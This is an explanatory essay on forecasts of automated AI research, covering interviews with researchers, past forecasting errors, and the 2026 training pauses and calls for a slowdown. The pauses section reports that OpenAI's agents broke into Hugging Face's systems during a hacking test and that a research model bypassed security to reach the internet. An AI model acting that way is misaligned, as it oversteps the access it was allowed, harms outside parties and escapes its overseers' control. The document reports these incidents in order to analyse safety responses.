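Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limits on computing power. The interviewers used a low threshold for automation, requiring only that AI could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models.

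Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce such ideas, partly because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will change a field. Fifteen participants similarly distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

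Company researchers said that they had seen repeated arguments that AI progress would slow turn out to be false. Academics said that their field had learned from decades of broken promises, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics added that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to take jobs there. Seeing unreleased systems helps researchers judge how quickly AI is improving, but is less useful for judging whether the improvement will continue.

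The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted some of the answers into them.

### Errors in both directions

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not passed either.

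In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would match the human brain's processing power before 2010. By his own estimate of the brain's power, supercomputers did so years before that date, but no machine of that time came close to human intelligence. He had wrongly assumed that intelligence would follow soon after the hardware. Forecasts today that extend a measurable trend to some threshold risk the same mistake.

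More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. Participants in the interviews put the time horizon of AI systems at one to two hours, and one planned on it doubling every four months. At that pace it would have reached three to seven hours by March 2026, when METR measured at least 16 hours, though different versions of METR's test are not exactly comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

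One of the interviewed researchers suggested watching for the point at which AI makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff now report a larger gain than that, yet people still direct the research. Either the staff are exaggerating or the milestone was less decisive than it sounded.

In these examples, people underestimated how fast AI would improve on a measure and overestimated what would follow once it did. A few cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt both sceptics who rely on low test scores and enthusiasts who rely on high ones.

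### Why the dates differ

Forecasters who agree on which event to predict can still give different dates because they extrapolate different trends. Suppose that in November 2026 a superhuman AI researcher was four years of progress away, measured at the pace before the recent acceleration. It would arrive in November 2030 if progress returned to that pace, in November 2028 if progress stayed twice as fast, and in about February 2028 if the pace started at double and then doubled again every year. The two-year gap between the first two dates depends on whether one year's acceleration lasts.

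The forecast date depends as much on the last tasks to be automated. If AI leads a quarter of AI research, and the share it doesn't lead halves every six months, that share falls to 10 per cent after about 17 months and to 1 per cent after about 37. Someone who thinks the last tenth is unimportant will therefore give a date about 20 months earlier than someone who thinks AI must lead 99 per cent of the research. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher partly avoids this problem, because a company could prefer an all-AI staff to an all-human one while people were still better at a few things. Clark's event is stricter because no person can take part.

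Clark favors 2028 over 2027 because he doubts AI's creativity. He adds that if no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. That would follow only if companies had been trying as hard as they could, and in the second half of 2026 they sometimes stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, and paused again in September after a research model bypassed security and reached the internet.

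| Company | What it paused | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Continuing |

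OpenAI's two pauses were short, and OpenAI says the first did not halt all research. Its new safeguards could delay it more than the pauses did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they add an average of 20 per cent to the computing power needed for parts of training. If that applied to all training, and the company's computing power was growing 3.3-fold a year, the safeguards would set it back by about eight weeks. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its leading models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

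Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its delay and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

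Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which makes the delay more likely to be real but less likely to be a new concession.

Anthropic has also begun an experiment that directly affects the generation time. It will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A fixed wait has a larger proportional effect on shorter generations. Two weeks would add about 8 per cent to a six-month generation and nearly half to a one-month generation.

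Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. This would set a minimum time per generation, which physical delays might not, and limit a company to four to six generations a year even if all other steps took no time. But a company could keep improving its models in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier, or describe work on capabilities as safety research, which Anthropic's rule exempts. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also said that the more precisely a government defines a legal threshold, the less closely the threshold matches the danger.

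### Who wants a slowdown

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they do not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, Clark and Pachocki among the signatories and quotes some who have doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

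Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. They did not agree on stopping. In his November essay, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The US government has not supported a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Lotz reports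 that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing, so the government's position could change.

### Forecasts at full speed

When Lifland and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. To predict what will happen, they would also have to estimate the chance of a slowdown and its effect. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60 per cent at full speed and 20 per cent with a serious slowdown, and the chance of such a slowdown is 30 per cent. The overall chance is then 48 per cent, which makes arrival in 2027 slightly less likely than not.

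Forecasts of this kind can also help prevent what they predict. The group published its November forecast partly to argue for an industry-wide pause. If governments imposed one and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. Clark states no such condition, so his forecast would be wrong, but that would not be evidence about the limits of current technology.

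### If rivals keep going

The usual objection to a slowdown is that competitors will not join it. Homeland Security News Wire compares AI with DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists agreed on limits at a conference in Asilomar, California. It argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back in this way, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

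How much a slowdown delays an explosion depends on how far ahead the participants are. If the leading company stops for a year and its closest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the same point three months later and then moves ahead, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only three months. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By the same reasoning, one American company acting alone could delay an explosion by a few months at most, and all of them together by six to twelve.

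Amodei has spoken of gaining an "extra year or two". On his own figures, American companies could gain one year only if their lead was at its largest, and two only if China cooperated or the lead grew beyond that. He proposes strict limits on chip exports, which could widen the lead. Chinese developers may also move more slowly than these figures suggest if they depend on copying American models, because a pause would leave them with less to copy. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The American lead could then disappear when companies most needed time to test what they had built.
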